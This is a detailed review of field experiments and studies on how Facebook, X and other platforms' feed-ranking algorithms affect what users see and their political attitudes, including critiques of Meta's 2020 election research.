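Ranking on Facebook increased the share of the feed made up of uvcivil posts and reduced the share made up of political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources. These shares can't be compared with the Twitter ratios, which measure reach. Ranking also increased the share of posts from sources on both political sides and reduced the share from sources in the middle. With the chronological feed, the share from sources that leaned the same way as the participant fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources that leaned the other way fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

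The result for untrustworthy sources may seem odd for a system that predicts engagement. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes it to a rule that demoted sources which repeatedly shared misinformation, and which a chronological feed does not apply. Guess and colleagues counted a source as untrustworthy if it had two or more reports against it, so their category probably overlapped with the sources that Facebook was already demoting. To that extent, the experiment measured how well the demotion worked, and it provides less evidence about false posts from sources that Facebook had not marked.

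People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platform, so they may have seen fewer political posts even though such posts made up a larger share of their feeds. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion to the time they spent, they saw about 9% fewer political posts in total, but about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources.

### No detected change in attitudes

Guess and colleagues expected the chronological feed to reduce both issue polarization (how far apart people are on policy) and affective polarization (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other). They also expected people to know less about the campaign and take less part in politics. The surveys showed no significant change in either kind of polarization or in political knowledge, and turnout was no different.

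This is good evidence that three months with a chronological feed did little to change the political attitudes of adults who had mostly used these platforms for years, at least during a bitter election. It is much weaker evidence about how ranking has affected politics over a decade. If years of ranked feeds had made people more hostile to the other party, removing the ranking for three months might not reverse that. Participants also had friends who still used the ranked feed, and they still watched television and talked to their families.

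Two companion experiments, run over the same three months, changed one feature of the ranked feed and left the rest in place.

In the first experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. Political news fell by more than half as a share of the feed, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. People clicked and reacted less, and they knew less about the news, but their attitudes did not change detectably. Guess told Princeton SPIA that reshared posts came more often from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing them all took away more good information than bad.

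The other experiment concerned echo chambers, the idea that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's leaning. Among 23,377 users, this cut like-minded sources from 53.7% of what participants saw to 36.2%, or from about 143 posts a day to 92. The share from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from sources without a clear leaning rose more. Participants saw slightly less incivility and misinformation. They also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

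None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

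So the study did not miss a large effect of reducing like-minded content. For ethical reasons, the researchers chose not to test the effect of increasing it. They point out that more time in an echo chamber might polarize people even if less time does not make them less polarized.

The project's fourth early paper was observational. Its researchers followed political news links among 208 million US Facebook users and compared three audiences for each link: the people who could have seen it, those who saw it, and those who clicked on it or reacted to it. Iyer reports that the liberal and conservative audiences grew further apart at each step. Ranking probably contributed to the separation at the first step, but so did habits such as how often people opened the app, and records alone can't show how much each contributed.

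### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), outside researchers Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued that the ranked feed in Meta's experiments had not been Facebook's normal one. Around the start of November 2020, while the experiments were running, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking. They were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election, when false claims of voter fraud were spreading. Bagchi and colleagues objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the control group's feed partway through. Without that information, readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

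To estimate how much the changes mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset that Meta had released to researchers. It records how often users viewed links to news articles. They classified more than a thousand outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades the accuracy of news sources. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in the period from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. Ratings from another company, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

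They compare this with the result of the experiment, in which the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower than the chronological feed's. (The table shows the same difference as a 68.8% increase, because it takes the ranked feed as the baseline.) They think the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of this difference.

Guess and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. Their original article acknowledged that the results might have been different if they had compared Facebook's existing ranking system with another alternative. The results therefore may not apply to every possible feed, but this caveat doesn't address Bagchi and colleagues' objection that the existing system had itself changed during the study.

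The 24% figure comes from comparing periods without a control group, so it can't separate the effect of changes in ranking from the effect of changes in the news or in what people posted. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate, that the two studies define untrustworthy content differently, and that the periods only partly overlap.

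Even if the 24% figure is accurate, it does not reverse the result. Untrustworthy posts made up about 2.6% of the ranked feed and about 4.4% of the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, the share without them would have been about 3.4%, still 22% below the chronological feed's. But 40 of the experiment's 91 days had passed by 3 November, and after allowing for this, the normal ranked feed's share would have been about 32% below. To erase the difference, the changes would have had to cut the share by 41% over the full three months.

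This calculation is crude because it applies a figure for news links to all posts. It suggests that even without the emergency changes, Facebook's ranking in 2020 probably showed people a smaller share of posts from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed would have, but that the published difference is larger than it would have been in an ordinary month.

The finding that time spent fell is more reliable. Some Facebook employees have said that the company withdrew the emergency changes for the sake of growth, according to reporting that Bagchi and colleagues cite. If the changes did make the ranked feed less absorbing, the difference in time spent would have been larger without them.

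The finding on attitudes is harder to judge. Both groups were studied over the same period, so the comparison between them is valid for the feeds they actually had. But if Facebook's normal ranking makes people more hostile to the other party, and the emergency changes temporarily stopped it from doing so, the experiment would have found no difference in attitudes, as it did. The reshares experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because it cut untrustworthy content by nearly a third without a detectable effect on attitudes, but it took place during the same weeks and used the same altered feed. The experiments therefore show that switching to a chronological feed in late 2020 did not detectably reduce polarization, but they can't rule out that Facebook's ordinary ranking had contributed to it.

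### What dependence on the company costs

Bagchi and colleagues note that academics now commonly register their plans before an experiment so that they can't quietly change the question later, while platforms register nothing. The timing and exact effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. A company that knew it was being studied could in principle improve its feed during the study, and outsiders would have no way of telling. Bagchi and colleagues do not accuse Meta of this, and Meta had an obvious other reason to act after the election.

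Meta gave the academics more freedom than companies usually do. It could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it could not block publication. The lead academic authors took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for more than 500 hours and judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But in a commentary for *Science*, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he concluded that the project should not be a model for others, because it had "independence by permission".

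Wagner's reasons had more to do with which questions were asked than with the answers. Academics who don't know how a company's systems work may not know what to ask for, and the company has little incentive to tell them. In an article reproduced in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he also said that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to have those papers finished first. The first papers got the most attention, though the order would not have changed the findings.

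When the papers came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. Platformer reports that Talia Stroud, one of the two academics who led the project, replied that the papers did not support all of Meta's statements.

Outsiders also have to trust the company's figures. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later study from the same project, Meta and a survey organisation collected the data, and Meta wrote the code that turned the platform's raw records into usable figures. The academics reviewed and approved that code.

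The Twitter study had even closer ties to the company, since most of its authors were employees and one was a paid consultant. They needed approval from Twitter's public policy, investor relations, intellectual property and communications teams before submitting it to a journal. They say that none of these teams asked for changes, and Twitter did publish a result that was awkward for it. They had also planned to study abuse and misinformation, but gave priority to politics in June 2020 because better outside data were available. Twitter offered other researchers only aggregated data, such as the daily number of users in each group who saw links from a given outlet. Those researchers can repeat the final calculations, but they can't check how Twitter counted impressions or try another definition of reach.

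Unlike Meta's experiment, Twitter's included people without asking them, so its groups were not limited to the small minority who accept an invitation to a study. Twitter's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the research, but no outside ethics board did. Meta's researchers needed consent to survey people about politics, and they had to use statistical weights to adjust for the kind of people who consented.

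Nobody can rerun either experiment on the system it tested. X has replaced the models behind its feed, and a later experiment on the platform, run without the company's help, tested a newer version. Facebook's ranking has also changed, making news less visible, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). Bagchi and colleagues published their criticism in 2024, using data that Meta had not updated since 2022.

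## Field experiments run without the platform's help

In 2023 X let users switch between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological feed, "Following". Researchers could therefore test X's ranking without asking the company, by persuading people to stay on one feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran this test with 4,965 American users and found that ranking moved some of their political opinions to the right. Other researchers have reordered people's feeds inside the browser, which lets them test rankings that no platform offers.

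### Paying people to stay on one feed

The polling company YouGov recruited the participants from its US panel in July 2023, after Elon Musk bought X and about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump. All used the platform at least several times a month. During a first survey, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds. They paid $2.50 to those who kept to their assigned feed and completed a second survey, on average seven weeks later.

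Before the study, 76% of the participants used X's default ranked feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments. One tested turning ranking on among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and the other tested turning it off among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed. Both compared people assigned to switch feeds with people assigned to keep the one they had.

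Without X's records, the researchers had to check for themselves whether people kept to their assigned feeds. In the second survey, 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Some participants were also paid extra to install a desktop browser extension that recorded which feed was active, and 89% of them had the right one. This check didn't depend on memory or honesty, but it covered only the times when people ran the extension, and it excluded phones. Gauthier and colleagues compared people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, so lapses would make the effects look smaller. Correcting for the lapses people reported changed the estimates very little.

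The extension also saved the first 100 posts under each tab, for 784 people at the start and 599 at the end. A language model labelled each post by political leaning and type of account, and human annotators checked a sample of the labels. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. Liberal posts were more common in both, at 33.0% and 32.0%, but ranking raised their share less. Posts from news organisations changed the most, falling from 26.7% of the chronological feeds to 11.3% of the ranked ones, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

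### Opinions after seven weeks

The table gives the results for all four groups. The first row is an average score for how closely people's policy priorities matched Republican priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are percentages of people.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
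| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching ranking on raised the score for Republican priorities by 4.7 points. It also raised the share of people who thought the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points, and lowered the share with a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points. People who switched ranking on were 3.7 points more likely to follow at least one conservative account. Switching ranking off changed none of these outcomes by more than about one point, and no change was statistically significant.

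The estimated effects of switching ranking on are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and from 1.8 to 13.0 points for Zelensky. Researchers who test several questions can also find an effect by luck, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

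Turning ranking off moved the same index by only 0.02, again in the conservative direction. The effects of turning it on and off add up to about 0.14, with a margin of error of roughly 0.10. They would add up to zero if turning ranking off exactly reversed the effect of turning it on, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

People did not change their party loyalties or become more hostile to the other side. On a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization, the effect was −0.004 standard deviations for switching ranking on and 0.002 for switching it off. The researchers suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change in seven weeks. Democrats hardly changed their opinions, so the changes that did occur seem to have been among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

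Participants also knew which feed they were using. This seems unlikely to have turned them against Zelensky by itself, because they did not know what the researchers expected to find. It could more easily have affected their answers about how much they used X.

### Why switching ranking off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users follow some of the accounts they discover in the ranked feed, and they still see those accounts' posts after switching to the chronological feed.

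The experiment supports the first half of this explanation fairly well. People who switched ranking on followed more political activists, and the whole increase came from conservative ones. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their "Following" tab was 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. No such difference existed at the start, so seven weeks of ranking had changed the chronological feed too, a possibility Lum and Lazovich had raised with a simulation.

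There is less evidence that the new follows last and keep people's opinions where they are. Nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again, so the researchers infer persistence from people who had used the ranked feed before the experiment. After seven weeks without it, these people were as likely to follow a conservative account as those who had kept it, and the share of conservative posts in their feeds had not changed significantly. But opinions can also last without the follows. Someone who has become convinced that the Trump investigations are an attack on democracy can go on believing it without reading more posts about them.

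The results in the table are consistent with either kind of persistence. After seven weeks, the people who switched ranking on scored almost the same on policy priorities and Zelensky as those who had used the ranked feed all along.

But the effects of switching ranking on and switching it off were measured in different people. Random assignment made those who switched ranking on comparable with those who left it off, but people who had chosen a chronological feed still differed from those who had kept the default. The chronological group was slightly older, whiter and better educated. Its members used X more often, and 73% of them used it for hard news, against 68% of the others. Perhaps people like this react to a ranked feed and most users don't. If so, switching ranking off would not change most users because ranking had not affected them in the first place.

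Gauthier and colleagues tested this by reweighting each group to match the other's demographics, and the asymmetry remained. They also used people's characteristics to predict who would have started with the chronological feed, and found that the effects did not vary with the prediction. These checks make demographics an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out unmeasured traits. The researchers mention one such trait, a desire for control, which could lead someone both to turn ranking off and to react differently when it comes back on.

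Many of the people who started with the chronological feed had probably also used the ranked feed before, since it was the default and they had to opt out of it. If ranking has lasting effects, this group already had some of them when the experiment began, and the experiment would have understated the effect of seeing a ranked feed for the first time.

Persistence is the better supported of the two explanations because it has some direct evidence, but this experiment can't settle the matter. Researchers could settle it by switching ranking on and then off for the same people, or by randomly assigning users when they open their accounts. Twitter's own experiment used the second method but did not measure opinions.

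### What an off switch leaves out

If ranking does have lasting effects, an experiment that only turns it off measures just part of its influence. Let Y(past, present) be a person's score on some attitude, given the feed she used before the experiment and the feed she uses during it. The full effect of ranking is the difference between someone who has always had it and the same person if she never had:

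full effect = Y(ranked, ranked) − Y(chronological, chronological)

This is the sum of two parts:

- Y(ranked, ranked) − Y(ranked, chronological), the part that disappears when ranking stops
- Y(ranked, chronological) − Y(chronological, chronological), the part that remains

In a hypothetical example, a person would score 60 if she had always had ranking, 59 if she had recently switched it off and 50 if she had never had it. The full effect of ranking is 10 points, but an experiment that turns ranking off would measure only 1 point, however many people took part. Running the experiment longer would help only if the other 9 points faded with time.

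Such experiments still validly measure what would happen to today's users if a platform or a law removed ranking. They also show effects that disappear soon after ranking is removed, such as the extra time people spend with a ranked feed. But when they find no change in attitudes, ranking may never have had an effect, or its effect may have lasted.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Meta's 2020 experiment found no political effects from a chronological feed partly because the effects of ranking persist after it is switched off. This is plausible for opinions about policy. It is less convincing for affective polarization, one of the main outcomes in Meta's experiment. Switching ranking on did not change affective polarization on X either, so there was no effect that could persist.

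### Reordering a feed inside the browser

Researchers can pay people to switch tabs, but only between feeds that the platform already offers. To test other feeds, they use a browser extension that changes the feed before it appears on the screen. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how such an extension works.

1. The user opens the site, and her browser asks the platform for posts. The platform selects and ranks them as usual and sends back a batch.
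2. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears and sends it to the researchers' server.
3. The server picks out the posts that matter to the experiment, such as political ones, and scores them. The scoring can be as simple as a search for keywords, or a language model can read each post.
4. The server puts the posts in a new order and returns them, and the browser displays them as if they had come straight from the platform.

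All this takes time, and a slow feed could itself change how people behave. Researchers therefore add the same delay to the control group's feeds, which go through the extension but keep their order.

The extension can easily move a post down by holding it back until the user has scrolled far enough. Moving a post up is harder because the extension receives only the posts the platform has already chosen. If the platform chooses by predicted engagement, a post that scores low may never reach the extension, even if the researchers want to promote it. They can add posts from elsewhere, including other participants' feeds, but a post may make less sense to someone who doesn't know its author. The method also can't change feeds in phone apps or the experience of a whole network of friends at once.

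### Demoting hostile political posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X during the summer of the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

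The 1,256 people who completed the study were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and had at least 5% political content in their feeds. Each took part in one of two experiments, which had separate control groups. The researchers left the feeds alone for three days and reordered them for the next seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, they added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

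Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American partisans. The intervals are wide, from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming and from 0.2 to 4.8 for the cooling. A 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% cut, but the two experiments used different posts, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether adding hostility has more effect than removing it.

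In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts also rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and people shown more rated it about 5 points higher. Sadness changed in the same way. Neither difference was detectable in the survey after the experiment, so these effects probably faded quickly. The researchers did not test how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

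Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so probably few gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This bias is a greater risk in an experiment where people choose a tab themselves.

The first version of the study reported no statistically significant drop in engagement. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group. The version later published in *Science* seems to differ. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, so a small drop in engagement seems more likely than none. The Decoder also describes the hostile posts as removed, but Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything." Participants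 could still reach those posts if they scrolled far enough.

### Five rankings on three platforms

A ten-day experiment on one site cannot show whether the effect would last or appear elsewhere. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. Each participant either saw one of the five rankings on all three platforms or was in a control group that kept the platforms' usual ranking.

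| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives departed from what people expect of them | Not significant |
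| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization. The researchers had planned to pool them, and the pooled estimate was a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations among 9,386 users. On a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 degrees is all extra warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 comes from people cooling towards their own.

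The pooled effect is statistically significant, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes the researchers had preregistered, and they found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. Of about 17,000 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, which reduces the risk of bias in comparing them, but the final survey had far fewer respondents than planned.

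An effect this small is consistent with the null results from Meta's experiments. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, could rule out only effects more than four times as large. The true effect of the five rankings may be larger than the estimate, because the extension worked only on computers and participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

The new rankings also had little effect on how long people used the platforms. On average, they cut active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and raised it by 19 seconds on X. The increase on X is evidence against the common assumption that companies have tuned their feeds so well for engagement that any change must reduce it. However, an index of users' recent experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had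 the best combination of results, since it reduced polarization without a significant decline in that index.

### A different ranking or no ranking

Both extension experiments used the platform's own ranked feed as the baseline and applied a second ranking to it for the treatment groups. Like a platform's test of a new version against the old one, they can't show how either the original or the re-ranked feed compares with a chronological one.

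Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts make people feel colder towards the other party. To conclude that X's ranking has this effect, one would also need to know that it shows people more hostile posts than a chronological feed would. They suspect that it does, because political posts in their data got more engagement than other posts. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so the inference is uncertain. Demoting hostile posts could reduce polarization even on a platform whose ranking already showed fewer of them than a chronological feed would. The extension experiments are therefore more useful for deciding how to improve a feed than for judging whether its current ranking increases polarization.

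Bluesky, a social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can compare several in one experiment. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a study led by William Brady, a professor at its business school. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, the researchers randomly gave 2,000 American users a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed or a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users. The engagement-based feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, although their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. The feed that limited extreme users showed people less toxic content than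 the engagement-based one, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

This experiment does measure the effect of ranking compared with no ranking, and the researchers knew exactly how their system worked. But they built the engagement-based feed themselves to resemble those of X and Meta, and Bluesky's users lean left. The percentages show what this kind of ranking can do, and X's or Meta's own systems could have larger or smaller effects.

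## Comparing two feeds for the same person

X can produce a ranked feed and a chronological feed for the same user at the same moment, so researchers can collect both and compare them. Each user serves as her own control, because her age, her politics, the accounts she follows and the day's news are the same for both feeds. Any difference in content must therefore come from how the platform selects and orders posts.

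With this design, researchers can see the feed a user would have had under a different ranking system and ask her how she reacts to each post in it. But the design can't measure how using that feed over time would change her opinions or habits.

### Ten tweets from each feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues used this design on Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. On average, just over two tweets appeared in both sets.

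Participants then rated the tweets in random order, with the two feeds mixed together. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it was hostile to the other side, and said how it made them feel about people on the left and on the right. They could take part up to four times, and Milli and colleagues collected 1,730 usable sets of answers.

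For each person, the researchers averaged the ratings for each feed and subtracted the chronological average from the ranked one. They then averaged these differences across people. To put all the outcomes on one scale, they divided each result by the standard deviation of the chronological averages, which measures how much chronological feeds differ between users.

| Outcome | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Effect (standard deviations) |
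|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |

The effect on hostility is about three more hostile tweets in every 100. Because such tweets were already fairly rare, this is an increase of more than a third. The effect on anger is the largest in the table, but it is only about a fifth of a point on a scale from 0 to 4.

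Among political tweets alone, 46% were hostile in the ranked feed and 38% in the chronological one. The ranked feed's higher score therefore can't be explained only by how much politics it contained, which affected the score because non-political tweets counted as zero on the political questions. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, rated the tweets instead of the participants, so they probably aren't caused by participants misreading people they disagree with.

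Tweets from the ranked feed made readers feel sadder and more anxious, but also happier. The researchers had expected ranking to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed that platforms choose systems that bring users back and that people return to what makes them feel good.

Participants reported their feelings about the other political side right after reading each tweet. Guess and colleagues, who found no change in affective polarization on Facebook and Instagram, surveyed people over three months. Both results can be right if the irritation soon passes.

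### What people say they want

A user may prefer a feed that shows angrier tweets than the chronological one. She may enjoy the angriest tweets from the accounts she follows but have no way to ask for only those. Milli and colleagues therefore compared users' revealed preferences (what they engage with) with their stated preferences (what they say they want to see).

Participants wanted to see tweets from the ranked feed only slightly more than tweets from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted to see the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to whether people wanted the political tweets they got.

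The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets they had already collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want them. The feed contained the ten highest-scoring of her roughly 18 different tweets, with ties broken at random. Participants said yes to at least half of the tweets on average, so the third feed worked mainly by leaving out those they did not want.

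The third feed, ranked by readers' stated preferences, contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness. It reduced hostility almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how their tweets made readers feel about either side. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore reduce hostility but still show people more posts that agree with them. Twitter's ranking had increased the share of political tweets from the other side, to 16% from 11% in the chronological feed.

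This trade-off may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side. A platform would also have far more than 18 tweets to choose from, so it could look for civil ones from the other side. The pattern may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preferences showed them fewer.

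*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted, such as even-handed political reporting instead of a sensational opinion piece. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they felt that the second kind was a better use of their time, and it made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again. The experiment suggests that stated preferences can predict something useful to a platform, although economists often distrust them because people may say what sounds good and then do something else.

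Platforms already make some use of such answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies predict how users would answer survey questions about a post, and that ranking partly by these predictions can improve retention. Platforms still rank mainly by engagement because they have far more data on it.

Asking about one post at a time may also miss part of what people want. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought about the feed as a whole and cared about its balance of perspectives. A user could reject every post from the other side when asked about each one separately and still want a feed that contains some of them.

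### Which accounts gained visibility

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to find out which accounts benefited from Twitter's ranking. More than three-quarters of the participants leaned left, so the researchers matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar people who leaned left. For each account, they then counted how many of these 376 people had it in each feed.

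Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, gained the most. His account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. Platformer reported during the study that Musk had created a special system to show users his tweets first. Some right-leaning commentators and accounts that posted curiosities also gained, while the satirical site The Onion, the Associated Press and the *New York Times* lost the most.

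Right-leaning accounts gained visibility relative to left-leaning ones, regardless of the user's party. Right-leaning accounts appeared in Democrats' ranked feeds about twice as often as expected from the accounts those users followed.

To look for an explanation, Efstratiou and colleagues compared 2,667 accounts on several traits at once. Accounts gained visibility if they posted more agitating tweets, meaning tweets that a language model judged to stir up conflict, or if Musk had replied to or retweeted them. Both traits were more common among right-leaning accounts. After adjusting for these and a few other traits, such as whether Twitter had verified the account, the researchers found that right-leaning accounts did no better than neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still did worse. The traits may therefore explain the right's advantage over neutral accounts, but they do not fully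 explain the left's disadvantage.

Efstratiou and colleagues say that these links are not necessarily causal. For example, Musk may have replied to accounts because they were already spreading widely. The analysis also did not adjust for how often an account posted. A chronological feed favours frequent posters such as news organisations, so some of their lost visibility may be due to this baseline rather than a ranking penalty. The researchers also had more posts from the chronological feeds than from the ranked ones, which would make a typical account appear to lose visibility. How much an account lost compared with others is therefore more informative than whether it lost visibility at all.

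### Users' values and the posts X promotes

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values people hold with the values in the posts X promotes. In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed an extension that collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds. The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, gender and party so that the sample would resemble the US population.

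The researchers used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, security and the protection of nature. Participants answered a questionnaire about how much each value mattered to them. The researchers used a language model trained on human ratings to label the values each post expressed. Looking only at posts from accounts the user followed, they estimated how expressing a value changed a post's chance of being promoted into the ranked feed.

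X's system favoured posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society. It disfavoured posts that expressed caring, dependability, the protection of nature and concern for all people.

To compare these results with a person's own values, the researchers used a rank correlation. It is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n values, where d is the difference between a value's positions in the two lists:

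rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Suppose a user ranks four values in the order caring, freedom, tradition, security, and the system favours them in the order freedom, tradition, security, caring. Caring has moved three places and the others one each, so Σd² is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The correlation is 1 − 72 ÷ 60, or −0.2.

The table shows the average correlations between users' values and the values in different sets of posts.

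| Posts compared with the user's values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| All posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts favoured by ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking favoured posts that shared them less. The average correlation for favoured posts was −0.15 across all users, a weak relationship. It describes the direction in which ranking shifts the feed, so a user whose followed accounts mostly share her values can still have a ranked feed in which most posts share them.

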